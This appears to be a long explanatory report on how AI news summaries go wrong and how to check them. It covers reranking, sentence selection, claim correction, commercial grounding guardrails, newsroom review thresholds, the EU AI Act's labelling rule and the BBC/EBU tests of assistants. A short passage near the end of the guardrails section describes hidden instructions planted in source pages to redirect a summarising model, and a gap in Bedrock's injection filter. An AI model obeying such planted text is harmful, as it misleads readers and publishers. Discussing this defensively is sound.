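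Three students compared 217 timeline entries with an earlier system's entries for the same dates. They preferred the new entries for faithfulness 68% of the time and for completeness 54% of the time. In one case, the earlier system's entry stated that the US Senate convicted Bill Clinton in 1999, while the new entry correctly reported his acquittal.

The five questions may not account for most of the improvement, because the prompts also contain a worked example. On three datasets, adding one example to a plain request produced two thirds to nine tenths of the full method's gain in word overlap with the reference timelines. The questions seem to have helped more with choosing the right dates, where the example alone made almost no difference.

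A later step asks the model to find causal links between articles and add them to the summary. It added "for medical treatment" to "Saleh arrives in the United States", which is useful if the articles support it. But removing the step barely changed the scores, and using it encourages the model to impose cause and effect, a problem Feng and colleagues found in summaries by large models. For the Leeds story, the step could easily produce "Police are questioning a man over the fire". Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra steps take more time and computing, but give no figures.

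### Choosing among candidates

A model can write many summaries of the same article, and some may be faithful even if the top-ranked one isn't. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tried to find the faithful ones with natural language inference models, scoring candidates with the formula that SummaC later used.

The first test used 107 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five candidate summaries, at least one correct and one incorrect. The summariser's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Using BERT to choose reduced this to 28.0%, but two of the other four inference models did worse than the summariser.

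BERT wasn't ready for the second test, so a model called ESIM chose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of summaries with errors rose from 26% to 29%. Eleven summaries improved and fourteen got worse, which could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. One article said the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five inference models gave a probability of at least 96% to the false summary claim that the home "was built for inspection".

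A larger pool also gives a weak checker more chances to go wrong. If every candidate were false and each had an independent 2% chance of fooling the checker, at least one would pass 10% of the time in a pool of five and 87% of the time in a pool of 100.

Better checkers have since made this approach more promising. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), which introduced DAE, found that a general inference model's success at reranking varied widely during training even as its entailment accuracy rose steadily, while DAE was more stable. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reported that ChatGPT chose the correct sentence from Falke and colleagues' pairs more often than their human annotators had. ChatGPT sometimes missed an error when given a single summary but chose correctly when given two side by side.

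### Agreement among candidates

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, add a second criterion. Their method, ConSUM, has the model write 16 candidates and another 64 summaries that serve only for comparison. Each candidate gets a consistency score, for how well the article supports it, and a consensus score, for how well it agrees on average with the 64 other summaries. The final score is

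$$0.75\,Z(\text{consensus}) + 0.25\,Z(\text{consistency})$$

where $Z$ expresses a score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that article's candidates.

The idea is that a random slip will appear in few of the 64 summaries while the main facts will recur, but a model's habitual errors will recur too. Suppose there are two candidates, the correct "Police are questioning a man" and the false "A man has been arrested". $Z$ is then always 1 for the higher-scoring candidate and −1 for the other. If the first has the higher consistency score but most of the 64 summaries mention an arrest, the first gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and the second gets 0.5, so the false summary is chosen. A model that has learned from noisy references to add first names would have the same problem, since most of its summaries would add one.

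The results depend heavily on which checker measures them. The table shows average scores from FIZZ, a checker that splits summaries into small claims. The consistency scores used to choose the summaries came from a similar checker, FENICE.

| Articles and candidates | First choice | Consistency only | Both | Consensus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned models, sampling | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
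| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned models, beam search | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 60.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| XSum, fine-tuned models, sampling | 16.9 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 21.4 |

In every row, choosing summaries by consistency alone scored higher than adding consensus, but MENLI, which ConSUM uses to measure consensus, generally gives higher scores when consensus is added. Human ratings matter more here because each measure gives higher scores to summaries chosen by a similar measure.

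Annotators rated BART's summaries of 50 articles for factuality on a scale of 1 to 5. ConSUM scored 4.87 and ordinary decoding 4.79. A version of ConSUM that used FIZZ for consistency scored 4.77, and consensus alone scored 4.74. The annotators saw no summaries chosen by consistency alone, so the study has no human evidence that adding consensus to consistency improves factuality.

ConSUM also requires a lot of computation, with 80 summaries and 1,024 comparisons between them for every article. No reranking method helps if the candidates are all the same. Pandey and Singh (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding via Constrained Optimization for Multi-Document Summarization* that this can happen when a confident model uses beam search.

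### Combining sentences from different drafts

A candidate with one false sentence may also contain the best account of another part of the story. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, therefore choose sentences instead of whole summaries. The model writes 12 drafts, and a program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates. MiniCheck scores how well the article supports each sentence, and a ROUGE-based measure scores how much of the article's content it covers. If $u_i$ is the weighted sum of the two scores for sentence $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is the similarity between sentences $i$ and $j$, the general aim is to choose the set that maximises

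$$\sum_i u_i - \alpha\sum_{i<j} R_{ij}$$

without exceeding a set number of sentences. The second term discourages repetition. The main version replaces this formula with a related one that also rewards variety. Finally, the program puts the chosen sentences in the order of the article sentences they most resemble.

| Articles and model | MiniCheck | AlignScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | 95.0 → 97.7 | 91.6 → 94.6 | 44.1 → 39.2 |
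| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 76.0 → 87.6 | 75.1 → 79.6 | 39.0 → 26.4 |
| Multi-News, PRIMERA | 63.1 → 85.4 | 53.3 → 71.3 | 41.1 → 36.7 |
| Multi-News, Llama 3 | 60.5 → 83.2 | 59.0 → 72.6 | 38.8 → 32.2 |

The MiniCheck gains are partly circular, because MiniCheck helped choose the sentences. AlignScore, a better test, also rose, especially on Multi-News, where the model has to combine several articles. But both checkers tend to give copied sentences high scores, and none of the study's measures tracks copying. The drop in ROUGE could reflect problems with the new summaries or with the references.

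In 100 blind comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, annotators preferred the selected sentences 61 times and the ordinary summary 26 times. They also rated the selected sentences higher on average for consistency with the article (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5). Only one undergraduate judged each pair, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators, but the margin is large, and the result is stronger evidence than ConSUM's 0.08 points.

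The ordinary summaries were slightly more coherent, because combining sentences from different drafts can obscure what a pronoun refers to. One draft of the Leeds story might say "Harlow Foods owns the warehouse. It said up to 60 jobs could be at risk." If the program takes only the second sentence and puts it after "Police are questioning a man in Leeds", a reader could take "it" to mean the police or the city, so the combined summary can be unfaithful even though each sentence was faithful in its own draft.

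The limit is also set in sentences rather than words. With a limit of three sentences, BART's selected summaries averaged 63 words and its ordinary ones 53, so an editor with a fixed space to fill would need a different limit. The method can't add a fact that is missing from all 12 drafts.

### Correcting one claim at a time

Correction starts from a finished summary and tries to change only what is wrong. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, call their method Multi-source Evidence Consensus Verification, or MECV. Given summary A of the Leeds article, "A man has been arrested", it would work as follows:

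1. A language model, Qwen-Plus, lists the claims in the summary. Here there is only one.
2. Qwen-Plus writes a search query for the claim. The program collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five web search snippets.
3. Two other models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read all this evidence. Each rates the claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted).
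4. The program averages the ratings. If the average is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus states what is wrong and proposes a correction, such as replacing the arrest with questioning.
5. Qwen-Plus rewrites only the faulty words, giving "A man is being questioned". The program then checks the new summary, and stops when no claim is above 0.5 or after three rounds.

In a longer summary every claim has to pass, which avoids the problem with averaging over sentences.

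Summary A might still get through at step 4. The article neither mentions an arrest nor rules one out, so a rating near the middle of the scale would be reasonable. If the two models give 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.45 and the program leaves the claim unchanged. A claim for which the program finds no evidence gets 0.5, which also passes. The method checks for contradiction rather than lack of support, so it can easily miss extrinsic hallucinations.

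The search in step 2 would probably not help either. The query comes from the claim alone, and "A man has been arrested" includes no place, name or date, so the snippets could be about arrests anywhere.

### How much did it correct?

Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 news summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark that creates errors by making small edits to correct summaries. Of these, 43 were faithful and 57 contained an error. Qwen-Plus graded factuality, and a separate inference model estimated how closely each summary agreed with the correct version. All scores are out of 100.

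| Summaries | Measure | Uncorrected | MECV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Factuality | 81 | 82 |
| 43 faithful | Factuality | 99 | 99 |
| 57 with errors | Factuality | 67 | 69 |
| 57 with errors | Entailment | 21 | 25 |
| 57 with errors | Contradiction | 72 | 69 |

MECV left all the faithful summaries unchanged, so it didn't over-correct, but it also left nearly all the false ones unchanged. Xie and Ni don't give the number of edits. If a successful correction raises entailment from about 21 to nearly 100, about three corrections would produce an average gain of 4 points across 57 summaries.

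The MECV paper emphasises that MECV's score of 82 is 22 points above the 60 that an earlier correction method, RARR, achieved with Bing. That comparison isn't meaningful, because RARR's score comes from another study with a different sample and setup, and the MECV paper's own summaries already scored 81 before correction.

Xie and Ni also don't test the parts of the method separately. No experiment removes Wikipedia, the web search or one of the judges, so the study can't show that using several sources or several judges helped. They changed only one component, Qwen-Plus. MECV did almost nothing with Qwen-Plus, and with Llama 3.3 in its place it made no edits to any of the 100 summaries. The scores were similar for this reason, though Xie and Ni present the similarity as a sign of robustness.

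The human ratings look much better. Three evaluators with training in journalism, communication or information science rated 50 summaries before and after correction. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while readability barely changed. This gain is hard to reconcile with so few edits. An average gain of 0.36 across 50 summaries is 18 points in total, and one summary can gain at most 4, so at least five summaries would have had to change. At the rate estimated above, a sample of 50 would contain one or two edited summaries. Either this sample was unusual or the evaluators gave different ratings to identical texts.

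MECV took about a minute per summary, so 1,000 summaries would take almost 17 hours if processed one at a time. A summary with five claims could require about 50 calls to language models in the worst case, though most needed only one or two rounds.

### Does outside evidence help?

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025), the source of RARR's score of 60, allows a better test of outside evidence. It applied two correction methods, RARR and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), to SummEdits news summaries using GPT-4o mini. In both methods, the model writes questions about a summary, answers them from some source of evidence, and rewrites the summary to match. RARR's prompts include six worked examples, which encourage small edits, while CoVe's include none. A language model graded the corrected summaries for factuality out of 100.

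| Evidence | RARR | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 62 | 45 |
| Google snippets | 56 | 50 |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 46 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 42 |
| The source article | 67 | 63 |

The source article was the best evidence for both methods. RARR's factuality was higher with no search than with any of the three search engines, although Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search. Bing did raise RARR's overall quality score from 65 to 69, and it slightly reduced contradictions with the correct summaries. Giving RARR passages from full web pages instead of snippets lowered factuality to about 50, apparently because many of the passages were irrelevant. The study has no scores for the uncorrected summaries, so it can't show whether any of these methods improved them on average.

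Searching the web for evidence is a strange first step when the article is available, as it always is to a publisher summarising its own stories. Even MECV includes only the first 2,000 characters of the article, or roughly 330 words. The average CNN/DailyMail article is more than twice as long, so a faithful claim from its second half might have only outside evidence to support it.

Outside evidence can also lead to a summary that is true but unfaithful to the article. Suppose another news site reports that police have arrested the man in Leeds. MECV's judges would see that report alongside the original article and could accept summary A, although the article says only that police are questioning him. The publisher would be reporting an arrest that none of its own reporters had confirmed. A corrector might also change a detail that was faithful to the article, such as replacing "four" people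 taken to hospital with "three" because another site gave that number.

An editor might want to know about both reports because the article may need updating, but they don't show whether the summary is faithful to the article. If a system combines evidence from the article and from other sources into one score, the editor can't tell which a claim depends on. It would be better to judge faithfulness from the article alone and report conflicts with other sources separately.

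### When correction goes too far

Search results also give a model more material to add to a summary. One faulty SummEdits summary said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken an "old" image of a galaxy cluster, which helped "biologists". The correct words were "new" and "astronomers". CoVe replaced this one-sentence summary with a paragraph about the telescope's purpose, including advice that it isn't suitable for biology.

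Another summary, about the arrest of Ozy Media's founder, called the struggling digital start-up "thriving". CoVe fixed this but added the founder's name and the chairman's resignation. It also included the arrest, followed by a statement that there was no information about it. RARR's version stayed close to the original length but changed "scheme" to "plan", which an editor would probably change back in a story about fraud charges.

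Across the dataset, CoVe's results were much further from the wording of the correct summaries than RARR's. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), CoVe's average distance was about 0.5, compared with 0.10 to 0.34 for RARR. When 25 computer science students rated ten examples from each method, RARR averaged 6.8 out of 10 and CoVe 5.4. Worked examples of small edits, like those RARR uses, are therefore a simple protection against over-correction, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

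In 2025, Google charged $5 per 1,000 search queries and Bing charged $10, while DuckDuckGo was free. At five queries per summary, the searches for 1,000 summaries would cost $25 with Google or $50 with Bing, not including the language model.

### Does a second model catch what the first missed?

MECV uses judges from two companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 30 of 100 false claims. If the misses are independent, only about 9 false claims will get past both judges, but as many as 30 could if the judges find the same claims difficult.

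The judges probably share some mistakes. They may have learned from much of the same text, and in MECV they use the same snippets, so one misleading web page can mislead both. In Zhang, Feng and Zhou's study of averaging bias, 17 of the 78 sentences that all five models flagged were faithful. If the models' errors were independent, all five would rarely flag the same faithful sentence. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a majority vote also did not beat the best single judge.

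Averaging loses some of the benefit of a second judge. If one judge correctly gives a false claim 0.8 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the claim passes. Flagging any claim that either judge rates above 0.5 would catch it, but would also send a larger number of faithful claims for rewriting, and the model might make them worse.

Fabbri and colleagues' combined checker suggests that a different type of checker may give a better second opinion than another language model. A program that compares names, numbers and quotations with the article costs almost nothing to run and doesn't depend on a language model's output. It would catch a change from "four" to "three", but not the change from "questioning" to "arrested".

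## Guardrails: when to publish, block or ask an editor

A checker only estimates whether an article supports a summary. A publisher also needs a guardrail, which is a rule for acting on that estimate, such as "publish if the score is at least 0.7, otherwise ask an editor". Two publishers can run the same checker on the same summaries and publish different ones if one withholds doubtful summaries and the other prints them with a warning.

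### Choosing an action

Suppose a checker gives a low score to summary A of the Leeds article, "A man has been arrested". The guardrail could do any of the following:

| Action | What readers see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish anyway | "A man has been arrested." | The false claim is public |
| Rewrite | "Police are questioning a man." | The new version may contain a new error, so it needs its own check |
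| Fall back on the article | Its opening sentence, about the fire and the four people in hospital | Leaves out the questioning |
| Withhold | The article without a summary | Faithful summaries disappear too whenever the checker is wrong |
| Send to an editor | A corrected summary, some time later | Staff time and delay |
| Label | "A man has been arrested", with a warning | Readers still see the false claim |

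Blocking a summary on a news site does less harm than blocking a chatbot's answer, because the reader can still read the article, while the chatbot user gets only an apology. The site can also show sentences from the article instead, which works well if the story opens with its main facts. A label, which Apple tried for its notification summaries, takes almost no work to add, but readers can rarely tell from it which claim to doubt.

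Publishing regardless of the score makes sense during a trial. For a few weeks, the program can log its scores while editors judge the summaries as usual. The publisher can then see what each threshold would have blocked. A program might also combine actions by rewriting a flagged summary once, checking the new version and withholding it if it fails again.

### How commercial filters set thresholds

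Some technology companies supply a checker and a guardrail together, mainly to keep chatbots to their source documents. They call faithfulness "grounding" or "groundedness".

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a grounding check in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. The developer supplies the article, the request and the summary. Bedrock scores the summary for grounding in the article and relevance to the request, and the developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99 (1 would block everything). Bedrock can replace a low-scoring summary with a fixed message. It can also just report what it detected, which suits a trial. The check accepts sources of up to 100,000 characters, enough for almost any news story.

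The same threshold can have different effects in the check's two tiers, Classic and Standard. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier allows for responses that involve reasoning, and scores different wordings of the same claim more consistently. "Four people in West Yorkshire were taken to hospital" would therefore probably score higher in the Standard tier. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for reasoning and conversation in that tier, and tells developers who change tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data. Developers can also change tiers by accident, because an update that doesn't name the tier resets the guardrail to Classic. A threshold chosen for Standard scores would then be applied to Classic scores.

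Microsoft's filter for Azure, its cloud service, gives developers less to adjust. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the fast mode returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and a slower mode explains which parts lack support. Developers state whether the text is a summary or an answer and whether the subject is medical or general, and the service adjusts its sensitivity to match. It has no setting for news, and Microsoft has tuned it only for English.

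Azure can also rewrite unsupported text to match the source. If a patient is Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary, the service returns the sentence with the name corrected. Microsoft presents this as a way to fix errors before users see them.

Developers can read and change the blocking rule in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library. The rule shown in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* refuses to respond if the fact-checking score is below 0.5. In the simplest setup, a language model is told to ignore outside knowledge and answer yes or no to whether the evidence entails the response. The library converts that answer to, in effect, 1 or 0, so raising the threshold to 0.9 would change nothing. Developers can instead use AlignScore, which can give scores between 0 and 1, and NVIDIA's reference page for *align_score.actions* gives the same cut-off of 0.5. But AlignScore performed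 close to chance when Tamber and colleagues used it to judge whole summaries by newer models, so that cut-off needs testing before anyone adopts it.

A guardrail also needs a rule for when the checker fails. A reasoning model may reach its token limit (1,024 by default) before giving a verdict, in which case NeMo scores the response 0 and blocks it. However, the developer must turn the check on for each message, so one missing line of code can let a summary through unchecked.

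NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes another NeMo example, in which an assistant withholds any answer that scores below 0.7 and offers to connect the customer with another agent. In one demonstration, the assistant declined to give out a phone number that its source didn't contain. The guardrail replaced this cautious reply because it scored only 0.45.

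A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a summary is 70% likely to be faithful, and a 0.7 from Bedrock can't be compared directly with a 0.7 from AlignScore. None of this documentation gives an error rate for news summaries, so a publisher has to measure the rate on its own stories.

### What happens to 1,000 summaries

Suppose a newsroom produces 1,000 summaries, of which 50 contain a hallucination. Its checker catches 80% of those 50 and passes 80% of the other 950. This checker performs slightly worse than FaithJudge did on difficult summaries with the help of human labels.

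The checker flags 40 of the 50 unfaithful summaries, and also 190 of the 950 faithful ones. Only 17% of the 230 flagged summaries are therefore unfaithful. Of the 770 that pass, 10 are unfaithful, or 1.3%, compared with 5% before the check. In general, if a share $r$ of summaries is unfaithful, and the checker catches a share $s$ of these and passes a share $p$ of the faithful ones, then

$$\text{unfaithful share of flagged} = \frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)(1-p)} \qquad \text{unfaithful share of passed} = \frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+(1-r)p}$$

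A stricter threshold catches more errors but flags more faithful summaries. In the table below, the middle column repeats the earlier example, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for the same checker. The last row assumes that an editor needs three minutes for each flagged summary.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries caught | 60% | 80% | 90% |
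| Faithful summaries passed | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| Flagged | 106 | 230 | 425 |
| Unfaithful among the flagged | 30 (28%) | 40 (17%) | 45 (11%) |
| Passed | 894 | 770 | 575 |
| Unfaithful among the passed | 20 (2.2%) | 10 (1.3%) | 5 (0.9%) |
| Editors' time | 5.3 hours | 11.5 hours | 21.3 hours |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one means editors read 124 more summaries and catch 10 more errors, or about 12 readings for each extra error. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one takes 39 readings for each extra error, nearly two hours of an editor's time. That time might be worth spending to avoid reporting an arrest that never happened, but it is hard to justify for correcting the attendance at a football match. A publisher can set a strict threshold for crime, courts, health and elections and a lenient one for everything else.

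The best threshold also depends on what the guardrail does with flagged summaries. If it blocks them instead of sending them to an editor, the strict setting requires no staff time, but it blocks 380 faithful summaries to stop 45 unfaithful ones.

Flags become less useful as summarisers improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries were unfaithful, the middle setting would flag 206, but only 8 of those (4%) would be unfaithful. An editor who opened ten flagged summaries would have about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong, and might soon stop reading carefully. It may then be better to flag fewer summaries than to keep a threshold chosen for an older model.

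Editors who see only flagged summaries never learn what the checker misses, so somebody should also read a random sample of the summaries that pass. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of 770 passing summaries were unfaithful, a sample of 100 would include none of those 10 about a quarter of the time.

### When the article itself is wrong

All of these filters check the summary only against the article, so they pass a summary that repeats the reporter's mistake. Automatic correction can make this worse. In one of Microsoft's examples, the service changes the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066 because the source gives 1066. If the source had the wrong date and the summary the right one, the service would presumably make the summary wrong. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

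When a reporter corrects an article, the old summary keeps its passing score. The publisher should record which version of the article each score refers to, so that a change in the text triggers a new check. It should also send Bedrock only the latest version. Bedrock evaluates several source texts together, so if the request contains both versions, it could still accept a number that appears only in the old one.

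Tampering is harder to detect. Somebody might break into a partner's website and alter a report, or hide text in a page where readers can't see it. If the hidden text contains a claim that Harlow Foods will cut 60 jobs, the model may repeat it and the checker will find support for it. Hidden text can also contain instructions to the model. Bedrock has a separate filter for such attacks, but according to AWS, the filter skips any text marked only as the grounding source. The developer must also mark the article as content to guard before the other filters will examine it. A publisher can reduce this risk by summarising only text from its own editing system and removing anything readers wouldn't see.

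An editor who knows the story may notice problems that a program checking the summary against the article isn't designed to catch, such as a number that looks wrong or a paragraph that doesn't sound like the reporter.

### Editors as a guardrail

Some newsrooms send every summary to a journalist, whatever its score. The BBC does so in its "At a glance" pilot, which covers only selected stories and followed 18 months of internal tests of generative AI, according to NewscastStudio. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, adds summaries to many of its articles to attract younger readers. Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences* describes a box of bullet points below the headline, mostly folded until the reader opens it. In a note in the box, NRK names OpenAI as the supplier of the AI service and states that its own journalists review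 the content before publication.

Reading all 1,000 summaries in the example would take 50 hours at three minutes each, compared with 11.5 hours for the 230 flagged at the middle threshold. Suppose editors catch nine in ten of the unfaithful summaries they read. Then 5 get through if they read everything, and 14 get through if they read only the flagged ones, because they overlook 4 and never see the other 10. An editor at a site that publishes twenty summaries a day could read them all in an hour, but a site that publishes thousands would need a large team.

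A checker can still be useful when editors read everything, because highlights like FactCCX's speed up their work. But a hurried editor may look only at the highlights.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the EU have had a legal reason to review summaries. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces, covers text that an AI system has generated or altered and that somebody publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation using the system must disclose that the text is artificial. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, it can omit the disclosure only if both of these conditions hold:

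- the text has gone through human review or editorial control
- a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it

Under July 2026 guidelines from the European Commission (2026), if a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, the summary needs a label unless somebody has reviewed it. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as published, so this part of the Act doesn't cover it.

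The guidelines also define a review as a person with relevant knowledge examining the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checking its facts. Spell-checks, automated reviews, quick approvals and merely having an editorial policy don't qualify. The publisher must make it easy to find contact details and the name or role of whoever holds editorial responsibility, but these can appear in its website's terms and conditions.

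A good consistency score therefore can't replace a label. If all 1,000 summaries concern matters of public interest, the 770 that pass the checker and go straight to the site need a label, while the 230 that editors properly review don't. If editors catch nine in ten errors, 4 of the 230 reviewed summaries (1.7%) would still be unfaithful, compared with 1.3% of the labelled ones. The two groups would be about equally reliable, so readers would be wrong to take the label as a sign of lower accuracy in this case.

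If an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies, so an automatic corrector like Azure's has to run before the editor reads the summary. When the reporter corrects the article and a model rewrites the summary to match, the new version needs another review or a label.

The Act is binding, but the guidelines are not, and the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the threshold for meaningful editorial control vague, but cites media policy researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi's view that normal professional editing meets it. Rozgonyi adds that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing. The Commission's guidelines support her view that normal editing is enough, since they let media companies rely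 on their existing editorial processes. But an editor who approves fifty summaries in ten minutes could not credibly claim to have checked the facts.

Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) introduces a research project on how newsrooms will apply the rule. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule doesn't require a summary to be accurate, so a false summary with a clear label complies with it.

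### Can a wrong summary mislead its reviewer?

Review works only if the reviewer notices the error. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) present evidence that a wrong summary can instead change what people remember. They first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise two 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. This test used one prompt and two very similar videos, so it is weak evidence about summaries of written news.

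In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, which differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later they read a summary, then answered twelve two-choice questions. Some summaries named the wrong sign. Sim, Eiger and Kohno had inserted this error deliberately, using text from other AI summaries, so the experiment didn't test mistakes the models made on their own.

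| | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| Read an accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Read a misleading summary | 44.8% |

Readers of the misleading summary did worse than if they had guessed, which would have made them right half the time. They hadn't forgotten the whole video, since 96.6% of participants remembered whether it was day or night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether people were told that an AI or a person had written the summary. Their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. A label that only names AI as the author may therefore do little to protect readers from a false detail.

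Sim, Eiger and Kohno argue that an AI's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. Participants in the study couldn't watch the clip again before answering, so the argument applies to a police officer who checks a summary against what they remember of an incident, but much less to an editor with the article on the screen.

Another experiment suggests that going back to the source helps. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory of the incident, but actively looking for errors largely reduced the harm, as did watching police body-camera footage. An editor who compares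 a summary with its article does something close to both, though neither study tested editors or news summaries.

One experiment came a little closer to newsroom conditions by using news-like material. In *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), 180 participants read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. For some participants, the AI mixed false details with true ones. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, participants then answered 15 questions about what the article had contained, five of them about the false details. Conversations with the misleading chatbot increased false memories. But these participants also had to answer from memory, right after reading.

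The greatest risk in a newsroom is probably that people review summaries without rereading the article. A reporter may approve a summary of their own story from memory, and an editor who read the piece in the morning may do the same in the afternoon. Someone who remembers that the police questioned a man could easily accept "A man has been arrested". A simple precaution is to show the article beside the summary and make the reviewer select the sentence that supports each claim. The reviewer would then find that no sentence supports the arrest.

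## How AI news summaries fare in use

A consistency score measures only how well a summary matches the article the model was given. But people often see AI news summaries in a chatbot's answer, above search results or on a phone's lock screen. There, the system also has to find the articles, identify which are current, name the outlets its claims came from and sometimes fit everything into one line. Reliability in use is the share of these summaries that are true, up to date, correctly attributed and not misleading, whichever step causes the failures.

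Suppose police in Leeds release the 34-year-old man on Thursday, and on Friday somebody asks a chatbot about the fire. If the chatbot finds only the original article, it may answer that police are questioning a man. A checker would pass this outdated answer because the article supports it. If the chatbot credits the BBC with a report from a local paper, the answer would mislead readers about the source even if every claim about the fire were right.

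### The BBC and EBU studies

The BBC ran the first large test of this kind. In December 2024 it asked four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) questions about the news, and its journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the 362 answers. It published the results in February 2025, then repeated the test on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

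BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the second round. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters also added their own questions. 271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers without being told which assistant had written them. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

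The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The last two columns come from the study's raw counts.

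| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Including inaccurate quotations raises the share with significant accuracy problems from 17% to 20%. When asked about a strike by Birmingham bin workers, for example, Perplexity gave three quotations, two of which appeared to be invented and one altered.

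Gemini had the worst overall result but the fewest factual errors. Its main problem was sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link or with a link to a different outlet. The test may have encouraged these attributions, because each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini followed the instruction only in how it worded its answers. Users who ask a question without that instruction might see fewer of these attributions. Without Gemini, the headline figure would be about 34%.

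### Why 45% is not a hallucination rate

An answer can be entirely true and still count towards the 45%, for example if it has no links or leaves out important background. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists many problems that aren't hallucinations, including sources that readers can't easily open, refusals to answer and an unsuitable tone. But an unsupported detail too minor to mislead anyone is a hallucination by most definitions and doesn't count as a significant issue.

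The 20% figure for accuracy is closer, but the journalists judged answers against the facts on the day, not the source article. A Copilot answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The claim may well have been faithful to the article, but it was almost twenty years out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

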